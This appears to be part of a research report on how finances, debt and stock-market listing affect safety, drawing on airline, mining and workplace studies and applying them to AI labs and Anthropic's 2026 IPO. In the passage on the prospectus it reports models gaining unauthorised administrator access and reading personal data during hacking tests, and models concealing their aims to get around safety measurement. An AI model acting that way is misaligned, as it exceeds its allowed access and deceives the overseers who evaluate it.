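Economists have studied how a company's finances affect safety and quality in older industries, which have many more companies and accidents to compare than AI does. The main difficulty is establishing cause. An airline could have many accidents because it is short of money, or be short of money because of its accidents, or bad managers could cause both. The more convincing studies therefore compare the same company at different times, or look at financial gains and losses unrelated to how well it was run.

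### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, analysed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study defined an accident as an event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Rose tested whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accident rate in the next. Because the margin came first, the cost of those accidents could not have lowered it. The analysis also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in air safety over time.

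An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation) had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 14%.

When Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the estimated link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise. This is good evidence that the link doesn't arise simply because some airlines are better run than others. Changes in management within an airline could still explain it, since a new team could improve both profits and safety.

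Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that cause no serious harm, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Incidents are far more common than accidents, so differences between groups of airlines are easier to detect in them. The table shows how accidents and incidents changed with each extra percentage point of margin.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
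|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000 departures a year) | 2.0–2.8% fewer | 4–8% fewer |
| Medium | 0.4–1.8% fewer | 1.9–2.7% fewer |
| Large (over 225,000 departures a year) | No clear effect | 0.7–1.4% more |

The accident figures alone are too imprecise to prove that an airline's size matters, but the incident figures strongly suggest it does. However, airlines report many incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them, which could explain why profitable large airlines seem to have more incidents. For the smaller airlines, Rose thinks a reporting bias would more likely hide the link between financial trouble and incidents than create it, because an airline in trouble would probably report less.

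Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose attributes this to small samples, which is plausible, since Rose's own results became too imprecise to be conclusive when split from 30 years into shorter periods.

A later study by Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's performance and its profitability goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Airlines close to their goal were the most likely to have an accident, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it. Madsen doubted that managers consciously traded safety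 for savings. If the result is right, more profit makes an airline safer only after it has passed its goal, and a study that looks for a straight-line relationship could easily miss this.

### Late flights and empty shelves

Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, examined lost baggage, punctuality and fares at airlines in financial trouble. These airlines mishandled more bags, and fewer of their flights arrived on time. Phillips and Sertsios tried to account for the possibility that poor service had caused the financial trouble.

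Bankruptcy affected quality differently from the distress that came before it. A plausible reason is that a US airline in bankruptcy can usually stop paying many of its old debts while it continues to fly, which leaves more money for running flights. If so, customers of a failing company have the most reason to worry while it is trying to avoid bankruptcy. This evidence is a limited guide to safety, mainly because an airline could lose more suitcases and still maintain its engines as carefully as before.

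Supermarkets are a closer comparison with an AI service that runs out of capacity. *Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) compared supermarkets' debts with how often they ran out of products. The stock data came from the records behind the US consumer price index. Government surveyors visit shops every month to note the prices of particular products, so their records also show when a product is missing. Chains that borrowed heavily ran out of products 8–9% more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*. With that increase, a shop that had been out of a product 5% of the time would be out of it about 5.4% of the time.

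A single customer would hardly notice such a change, but regular customers might eventually go elsewhere. After Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986, it cut its inventory by $75m within two years. This saved $19m a year, but Matsa estimated that it reduced long-run profits by about $68m. Which figure is larger depends on the period, because four years of savings would come to $76m. The example still illustrates how a company can save money immediately but lose customers later.

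The main weakness is that supermarkets choose how much to borrow. New owners who borrow heavily to buy a chain might have cut its inventory even without the debt.

Competition had a larger effect than debt. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, found that competition from Wal-Mart reduced the number of out-of-stock products by about a third. Customers can see an empty shelf and go to another shop, so a supermarket with a strong rival nearby has good reason to keep its shelves full. Competition may not improve the kinds of quality that customers can't see.

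### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. They found that when a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. These increases are larger than other researchers' estimates of how much injuries fall after a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

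This result comes from comparing each workplace with itself over time and allowing for changes in its industry and state. Injuries rose after companies took on more debt but not before, so the cost of injuries probably didn't drive them to borrow. Cash was a much weaker predictor of injuries. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself. Companies that hold a lot of cash may be safer for other reasons.

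To better identify cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others'. In 2004 the US government temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits that companies brought home, from 35% to 5.25%. In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis made it hard for companies to replace loans that were coming due. Between 2002 and 2009 large swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses. In each case, they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

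| Event | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries when cash rose | Less certain when comparing workplaces in the same industry |
| Financial crisis | 11.9% more injuries when cash fell | Injuries in the two groups were already changing differently |
| Oil price changes | 8.4% fewer injuries when cash rose | Only 150 affected workplaces, from 19 companies |

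The effects in the table are larger than those Cohn and Wardlaw observed, because the table assumes a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow and the events caused smaller changes. The tax cut reduced injuries by about 2.4%, and the estimate of 8.7% assumes that a windfall more than three times as large would have had a proportionally larger effect. But all three results are in the same direction, and whether a company was affected by one event was almost unrelated to whether it was affected by another. A single hidden cause is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

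However, Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, which found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. That study had a small sample and did not compare each company with itself over time. Its result and Cohn and Wardlaw's could also both be right if companies short of money cut spending that prevents injuries but keep obeying the rules that inspectors check.

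Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) found no link between financing constraints and the rate at which employees caught COVID at work in 2020. Infections were more common in workplaces that had had more injuries before the pandemic, even within the same company. This suggests that a site's habits and managers can matter more than the parent company's finances. Many COVID precautions were also fairly cheap, so a shortage of money may have been less of an obstacle to taking them than to replacing a dangerous machine.

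Lenders can make workplaces less safe when they intervene in a company. Many loans require the borrower to keep its debt below a set level or its profits above one, and a borrower that breaks these terms gives its lenders more control. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries increase after such breaches, which it attributes to pressure to cut costs. Earlier research had mostly found that lenders' supervision improved companies' performance. Both findings can be true, because lenders want to be repaid and may lose little money when an employee is injured.

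### Product recalls

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failure, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The study included two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries and were outside any one company's control, which makes it less likely that bad managers caused both the debt and the recalls. As another test, it compared companies by how much debt they had to repay when the financial crisis began.

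Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a company can have a dangerous product and not recall it. A company short of money has a reason to delay an expensive recall, so the study may understate the problem. But lenders and regulators may watch a struggling company more closely and find faults that would have gone unnoticed at a healthier one.

### When good business makes work more dangerous

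Companies often have the most money when demand for their products is highest, which is also when stopping work for safety loses them the most sales. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* by studying US metal mines. World markets set the price of metals such as gold and copper, and a single mine is too small to affect it. A price rise therefore increases a mine's income for reasons unrelated to how the mine is managed.

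The researchers combined the prices of 16 metals and ores with mines' injury and inspection records from 1983 to 2015. When a metal's price rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% in the next quarter. At that rate, a 20% price rise would mean about 3% more injuries. Inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price, including more that they blamed on serious employer negligence.

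Injuries increased partly because mines hired more people when prices rose, and new workers have more accidents. But injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months. Serious injuries rose too, so the increase doesn't just come from workers reporting more minor ones.

Many mining companies own several mines that produce different metals. If the price of copper rises, a company with a copper mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both, but an hour of safety training at the gold mine loses no more revenue than before. Charles and colleagues found that injuries at a mine fell when prices rose for the metals the company's other mines produced. Extra money made mines safer, but when it came from a higher price for the mine's own metal, the pressure to produce more outweighed this benefit.

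This may also explain why some economists have found more injuries at companies short of money while others have found more injuries during economic booms. The main weakness is that mining is unusual, because higher prices can make it worthwhile to dig in unstable ground that a mine would otherwise avoid. Few other businesses become more dangerous in quite that way.

### Which companies cut, and what they cut

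The link between money and safety is strongest in companies that are small or already in trouble. Rose found it mainly in smaller airlines. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study by Dionne and colleagues in which debt affected airline accidents only when an airline owed more than it owned. In Cohn and Wardlaw's own study, the tax cut and the oil price affected injuries more at companies with larger debts. These results suggest that finances affect safety much more at a company that can barely pay its bills than at one that can already pay for safety comfortably.

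Rich companies can still create the same pressure internally. BP was one of the largest companies in the world in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A US government board partly blamed cost-cutting at the refinery, where BP had decided not to replace a worn valve. A site manager with a tight budget may have to choose between safety and other spending, however much money the parent company has. OpenAI's Superalignment team faced a similar constraint when it asked for chips.

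There is less evidence that companies first cut the kinds of quality that customers are slow to notice. Cohn and Wardlaw make a good argument that they would, because safety spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure. Filer and Golbe's finding would also be consistent with companies protecting what inspectors check and cutting the rest. But each of these studies measures only one or two kinds of quality. To establish which cuts came first, researchers would have to track both visible and hidden quality in the same companies as their finances got worse.

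The effect of regulation is also uncertain. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects US airlines, may limit safety cuts more at large airlines than at small ones. But large airlines may also find it easier to borrow, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Underground mines were inspected four times a year and surface mines twice a year throughout the period Charles and colleagues studied, but mines still broke more rules when prices rose. Regulation may limit how far safety falls without removing the incentive to cut it.

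### How far the findings apply to AI

A similar study of AI labs would have far too little data. Rose's sample contained nearly 980 accidents, and even that was barely enough to detect the overall effect. If each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had one comparable accident a year, collecting that many would take more than a century. It is also unclear what to count. Aircraft crashes are easy to identify, but a lab's most important safety failure might be a dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed in a model.

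Several differences suggest that the older studies underestimate the effect of money on AI safety. Rose argues that finances are more likely to affect safety when an airline knows more about its own safety than outsiders do. Passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to avoid or penalise a dangerous airline, and inspectors enforce minimum standards. Outsiders know much less about an AI lab, so it could cut safety work with less risk of being found out.

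Airlines also differ less from one another than AI companies do. Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though it is arguably the most important part of what they sell, and that market failures leave the mainstream airlines with very similar products. AI companies' safeguards vary much more, as FAR.AI's tests showed, so finances could affect them more.

The companies in the older studies also paid for much of the harm they caused. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, though they caution that this figure depends on many assumptions. If companies cut safety even when injuries cost them this much, a lab whose mistakes mostly harm strangers has even less reason to protect its safety budget when money is short. The incentive is weaker still for accidents too large for any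 lab to pay for.

Other differences could reverse the effect, which makes the older studies a poor guide. The most important is how companies spend extra money. A richer airline can buy newer aircraft, which are usually safer. A richer lab can pay for more safety research, but it can also train a more powerful model that could do more damage. If extra money reduced the chance of an accident by 7.4%, as in Rose's study, but doubled the harm an accident would cause, the expected harm would rise by 85%.

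AI labs are also racing each other, whereas an airline that skips maintenance for a year saves some money but doesn't gain a permanent lead over its rivals. The older studies mostly measure how a company's finances affect its own safety, so they would miss much of the harm if one lab's finances led other labs to be less careful.

The mining study is the most relevant to independent labs because they are growing fast. Anthropic's money comes from a boom in demand for its product, and when chips are scarce, its safety researchers compete with paying customers for them. The evidence from mines suggests that the boom will put pressure on safety work even while funding more of it. A fall in demand would free chips for safety research if the lab could still afford them.

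Google DeepMind is more like a gold mine whose owner also has a successful copper mine. When Alphabet earns more from advertising, it has more money for AI safety, and the chips that safety researchers use don't become more valuable for serving AI customers. The mining study therefore suggests that advertising profits should do more for safety than an equal amount earned from selling AI. Google DeepMind scores below both Anthropic and OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, which doesn't fit this prediction, but a ranking of different companies can't test what happens when one company's income changes.

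Debt matters less for the independent labs, which depend mostly on shareholders' money. The studies of supermarkets, injuries and recalls apply more directly to the heavily indebted companies that build data centres. If such a company cut maintenance or spare equipment to repay its lenders, the labs that rent from it would have more outages even if they had plenty of cash.

The older evidence is a better guide to reliability than to safety. Customers notice a failed request immediately, just as they notice an empty shelf, and AI services handle so many requests that researchers could detect small changes in the failure rate. They could test whether a lab's service improves after it raises money, allowing for the year or more that new computing capacity can take to arrive. Matsa's work on competition also suggests that labs will try harder to avoid outages when their customers can easily switch.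 But a lab may be unable to buy more chips during a general shortage, whereas a supermarket can usually order more stock.

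## What a stock-market listing changes

A company that lists on a stock exchange lets anyone buy and sell its shares, usually through an initial public offering (IPO) in which it sells new shares to the public. The offering raises cash, but other effects of listing last much longer. The company has to publish audited accounts, shareholders can sue it over misleading statements, its share price responds every day to what it does, and its staff can easily sell their shares. Some of these changes give a lab more reason to be careful, and others more reason to take risks.

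### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic began trading on the US exchange Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days earlier, set out a plan to sell 825m shares at $70 to $78 each. The final sale was 980m shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It raised $81.3bn, about a third more than the plan would have raised at the midpoint of its price range, and was the largest IPO in history.

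About $2bn of the $81.3bn went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Anthropic later reported a higher figure for itself, $91.6bn, because the banks running the sale had an option to buy 147m extra shares. At $83 each, those shares and the ones Anthropic was selling add up to exactly $91.6bn. The $26bn private sale was separate.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). On 24 November, their fourth day of trading, they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

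### Cash that never falls due

Anthropic had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The two share sales added almost $118bn before fees, bringing the total to about $250bn. Even with no revenue, that would cover its purchase commitments until about spring 2029 if they fall due evenly after the first year. The company also has to pay staff and other bills.

Anthropic never has to repay this money, so it can delay a release more easily than it could if it had borrowed the money. Amodei made a similar argument on the first day of trading, when he said that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", NPR reported. But the money gives Anthropic no new reason to be cautious. The company can also spend it on training more powerful models, and investors who pay $83 a share presumably don't expect it to leave $250bn in the bank.

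Listing should also make Anthropic less dependent on Google and Amazon for funding, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. This is only partly true so far, because suppliers and partners provided more than a fifth of the new money through the private sale, and Anthropic still depends on Google and Amazon for chips.

### Accounts and outside scrutiny

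Before October 2026, outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's finances from leaks and other companies' documents. For instance, SpaceX's filing for its own listing revealed that Anthropic had contracted to pay $1.25bn a month for compute, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish results every quarter and audited accounts every year. Customers can use these reports to judge whether the company is likely to stay in business, and suppliers can judge whether it can pay for what it has ordered.

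Audited accounts reveal much less about safety. An auditor checks whether a lab recorded its revenue correctly but doesn't assess whether it tested a model properly. If a lab doesn't report its safety research spending separately, it could cut that research by half and outsiders would see only a small fall in its total research costs.

Listing may still improve safety by attracting attention. In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found fewer workplace injuries at listed US companies than at comparable private ones. The simple averages in the paper's appendix are 8.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers at listed companies and 9.1 at private ones, a difference of about 8%. For cases serious enough to keep people away from their normal work, the difference is 6%.

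Liang and colleagues, in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022), attribute the difference to journalists and regulators. The media paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and inspectors made more unscheduled visits to them and imposed larger penalties. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, which suggests that press coverage had helped keep injuries down. This result is hard to explain if the difference arose only because safer companies are more likely to list.

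Other research conflicts with this. Gilje and Wittry's *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2021) found that safety in US coal mines got worse under listed ownership. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw reported in 2017 that injury rates fell significantly when private equity firms bought companies, and argued that leaving the stock market relieves pressure for short-term results. Rates fell even though private equity buyers usually add debt, which other studies link to more injuries. But new owners often replace managers, so leaving the stock market may not explain the improvement.

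Listing could plausibly both attract scrutiny and create financial pressure, with different results in different industries. For AI labs, the extra scrutiny is probably small. Journalists already covered Anthropic and OpenAI intensively as private companies, and labs have no equivalent of the workplace inspectors in Liang and colleagues' study. Journalists are also much better at discovering outages and break-ins than skipped safety tests.

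### What Anthropic told investors about the dangers of AI

Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it listed, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Its most widely reported warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Several others are more specific:

- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access and read someone's personal information.
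- Its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to make later models safe.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
- A catastrophe caused by AI could exceed what the whole insurance industry is able to cover.

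In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reported the warnings about research, measurement and insurance. Anthropic also told investors that it may not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*).

The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence of how worried the company is. The IPO researcher Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus leaves out something important, while an unnecessary warning does the company little harm, so lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of.

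The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that these warnings still deserve more weight than a lab's ordinary statements about safety. Talking about extinction has helped Anthropic stand out from its rivals, but the company is legally responsible for what it says in a prospectus. This is a good reason to take the specific disclosures seriously. A company gains little by falsely telling investors that its models broke into other people's computers. The general warning about extinction is less informative, because Anthropic's leaders had been saying it for years.

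### Lawsuits reward accuracy more than caution

In the US, if a prospectus was seriously misleading, people who bought shares in the offering can generally claim the fall from the price they paid, except for any part of it that had other causes. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a safety problem, and its shares fell by half from the offering price, to $41.50, when it came out. Buyers of the 1.127bn shares in the offering could together claim up to $47bn. A listed lab therefore has a strong reason not to lie about known dangers.

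However, this kind of lawsuit punishes companies for misleading investors, not for endangering the public. A lab that accurately describes a danger and then carries on as before has protected itself from such a suit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. For instance, the prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about the risks to everyone else.

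The threat of lawsuits could also make a lab less open. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic tells investors that opponents in a lawsuit could cite its statements about the dangers of AI. A private lab that publishes an alarming experiment can worry mainly about its reputation, but a listed one also has to consider whether a shareholder's lawyer will later cite the experiment as proof that the company knew about a problem. The lab could fix the problem, but it would be cheaper to stop doing such experiments or to describe the results so vaguely that nobody can use them.

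Anthropic also lists its safety views as a business risk, saying they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It has already had one expensive dispute of this kind. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, whoever wins in court.

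This refusal was costly, but Anthropic made it as a private company. A similar decision made while its shares were trading would be much better evidence about the effects of listing.

### A price that reacts every day

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that are bad for profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to pressure the company. Outside shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so a fall in the share price would have to influence the company through something other than a shareholder vote.

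A lower share price could make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. To raise $20bn at $83 a share, it would have to sell 241m shares. If the price fell by 10%, it would have to sell 268m. The extra 27m shares would be worth about $2bn, which is a small cost for a company worth more than $1tn. NPR puts the total value of employees' shares at $232bn, so the same fall would reduce it by about $23bn. For now, a low share price would probably put more pressure on Anthropic through its staff than through the cost of raising money.

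A short delay to a model could lower a company's share price by far more than the immediate loss of revenue. In the example of a $5bn model, a two-month delay loses $830m in sales. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's market value, so in theory the price shouldn't react much. But investors might take the delay to mean that the model has serious problems, or that the company will delay every later model too.

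The fall would be smaller if investors had already taken the company's caution into account. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. An investor who paid less for that reason has little reason to complain when the company gives up revenue for safety. But if Mowshowitz is right that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to do this, the offering may have raised more money, and investors may react worse to the first expensive safety decision.

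A share price can also encourage caution. If thieves stole a lab's most valuable model, or an accident led the government to ban its products, the shares would fall, so shareholders want the lab to prevent such events. Suppose a company worth $1tn has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would destroy it. The expected loss is $10bn a year, and shareholders should be willing to pay almost that much to remove the risk.

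However, share prices are a poor guide to the risk of human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would describe that risk in an offering document. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds, gold and every other investment. The risk of extinction therefore gives someone who cares only about money no reason to prefer those investments to Anthropic's shares. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, yet investors bought more shares than the company had first planned to sell, and at a higher price.

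### What the first weeks of trading can tell us

Anthropic's share price has moved a great deal, but we can learn very little from this about how investors view safety. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that on 24 November the shares were 34% below their peak of $115, and that the reason for that day's fall was unclear. The price was already below the IPO price of $83 before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Investors had been selling AI shares for weeks, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned shortly before the listing. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers remained positive.

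By 4 December, Anthropic's shares had traded for 11 days. If a share typically rises or falls by 4% a day for unexplained reasons, researchers can't detect the effect of a single safety decision that lowers it by 1%. They would need to average the price changes after about 64 similar decisions to be reasonably confident that the effect was real. Anthropic may not make that many major safety decisions in a decade.

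The share price also can't show what the company decided not to do. If managers release a model early because they fear a delay would lower the price, there may be no fall to observe.

### Pressure to meet forecasts

Financial analysts forecast what listed companies will earn each quarter, and investors can react severely when a company misses the forecast. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell by 22% in 2005 after its quarterly earnings were one cent per share below the forecast.

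This pressure appears to affect safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combined US workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 with analysts' forecasts for 868 listed companies. It focused on periods when a company met or only just beat its forecast, because earlier research had shown that such companies are more likely to have done something unusual to reach it. Injury rates were 5–15% higher in those periods, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with about one in 27 elsewhere.

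Companies that only just met their forecasts had more injuries than either those that missed them or those that beat them comfortably. This helps rule out the explanation that injuries rose just because a company was doing badly, since the companies that missed their forecasts should then have had the most. Madsen found a similar pattern in airlines, which had the most accidents when they were close to their profit goals.

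Caskey and Ozel also found signs of how this happens. Employees at companies that just met their forecasts had heavier workloads, and the companies made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, a category that includes some safety spending. The study can't show what managers intended, and companies that regularly come close to their forecasts may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

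A lab could face the same temptation. Suppose its quarterly revenue is likely to be $200m below analysts' forecasts, a gap equal to a little over 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and a new model would bring in $100m a week. The lab would meet the forecast if it released the model two weeks before the quarter ends, but not if it spent those two weeks on more safety tests. The delay would lose the same amount of revenue at any time of year, but near the end of a quarter it could also cause a large fall in the share price.

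The end of a quarter is therefore a good time to look for rushed releases. With enough listed labs and several years of data, researchers could test whether labs release more models in the last weeks of a quarter and whether those models have more safety problems. Anthropic has not yet reported a full quarter as a listed company.

### Investment and research after listing

Forecasts may also discourage spending that takes years to pay off. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with similar private ones, using around 300,000 annual company records from 2001 to 2011 (Asker and Ljungqvist, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*). Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to changes in their investment opportunities. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react most strongly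 to earnings news, which supports the explanation that managers were trying to protect short-term results.

In an earlier version of the study, Asker and colleagues estimated that pre-existing differences, such as the companies' maturity, explained at most a third of the gap. The main weakness is that researchers can match companies only on what they can measure, so a company that chose to stay private may still differ in other ways from a listed one of the same size and industry.

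If listed labs invest less, they might order fewer chips and develop powerful models more slowly, which would give safety research more time. But they might also cut research into controlling future models, because it adds to costs now and may not help sales for years. Customers could suffer too, since a lab that orders less capacity has less to spare when demand rises. Anthropic signed most of its compute contracts before it listed, so any such effect would probably appear first in its next round of orders.

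*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein 2015) compares research at companies that completed their IPOs with research at companies that filed for one but withdrew. This is more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a company that decides to list may already be changing in ways that affect its research. However, weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw, which could also distort the results.

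Bernstein avoided this problem by using changes in the Nasdaq index while each company was preparing its IPO. A company that filed just before a fall in the market was much more likely to withdraw, and that timing had little to do with the quality of its research. Almost a third of the IPOs that companies withdrew between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), the average quality of companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after listing. Companies that stayed private showed no such change. A draft of the same paper (Bernstein, 2011) put the decline at 50%. Many skilled inventors left the listed companies, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying other companies' inventions.

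*Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* which found that newly listed companies introduced more innovations and a wider variety of them, but that these were more conservative. This is compatible with Bernstein's result, since a company can release more products while doing less original research.

If the same happened at a lab, we would expect more frequent product updates and fewer speculative projects. That could hurt safety research, because controlling AI systems much smarter than people may need ideas that nobody can yet connect to a product. Fewer speculative projects could also make a sudden leap in capability less likely, which would make AI progress less dangerous. Bernstein's patent data are an imperfect guide to either effect, because much of a lab's important work is never patented and the companies in the study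 were mostly far smaller than Anthropic.

### Staff with shares they can sell

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232bn, or about $44m each on average. NPR also puts each of the seven founders' stakes at more than $20bn. If the $232bn includes those stakes, the other employees hold less than $92bn, or at most about $17m each on average. Individual holdings probably vary widely, since people who joined early usually have many more shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading.

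Employees' shares were already valuable before the listing, because investors valued the company at close to $1tn. But employees can now see what their shares are worth every day and sell them much more easily. An employee with $17m of shares who hears that a model may be delayed can work out that a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $850,000. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release now have a large personal stake in that decision. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told NPR that the new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

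Money can also make employees more independent. Someone who has sold $1.7m of shares can afford to resign over a decision they think is dangerous, or to risk their job by arguing with their manager. An employee of a private company may have to stay until they can sell. On balance, listing probably gives employees more freedom to object, although those who still hold most of their wealth in shares have more reason not to.

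Bernstein's findings suggest that many skilled people may leave, and the effect on safety would depend on which ones. The early employees who came from the AI safety community are probably among the richest, so the company could lose the people most willing to insist on caution. New recruits may be just as skilled but have joined a trillion-dollar company for different reasons.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, before the listing. Nolan reported that on the first day of trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre of its work.

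### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but then put it off. According to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026), Altman said in September that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public." He ruled out a 2026 listing and said OpenAI had a lot of safety and alignment work to do first.

Before the safety explanation, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In June, reports said that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1tn and had turned down an earlier listing at a lower price. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) points out that the expected date had been 2027 for months, while the reason for it changed from readiness to valuation to safety.

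Altman's concern could still be sincere. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, after OpenAI's first explanations, and a company can have several good reasons for the same decision. But if OpenAI was already planning to wait until 2027, postponing for safety reasons lost it little or no money, so the postponement is weak evidence that it would sacrifice money for safety. By November, falling AI share prices and OpenAI's flat revenue had given it another financial reason to wait.

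Altman's comment suggests that he expects listing to make some safety decisions harder. Apart from the demands on managers' time, a period of intense safety work would be a worse time to list only if shareholders' reactions affected the lab. But staying private doesn't remove the pressure. OpenAI still has to persuade private investors to fund it, and a company that plans to list next year has a strong reason to show fast growth this year.

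Waiting to list protects OpenAI from the stock market, but it also leaves outsiders less informed, because the company can avoid disclosing its margins, contracts and safety incidents. Outsiders know much less about these at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

### SpaceX and the labs listed in Hong Kong

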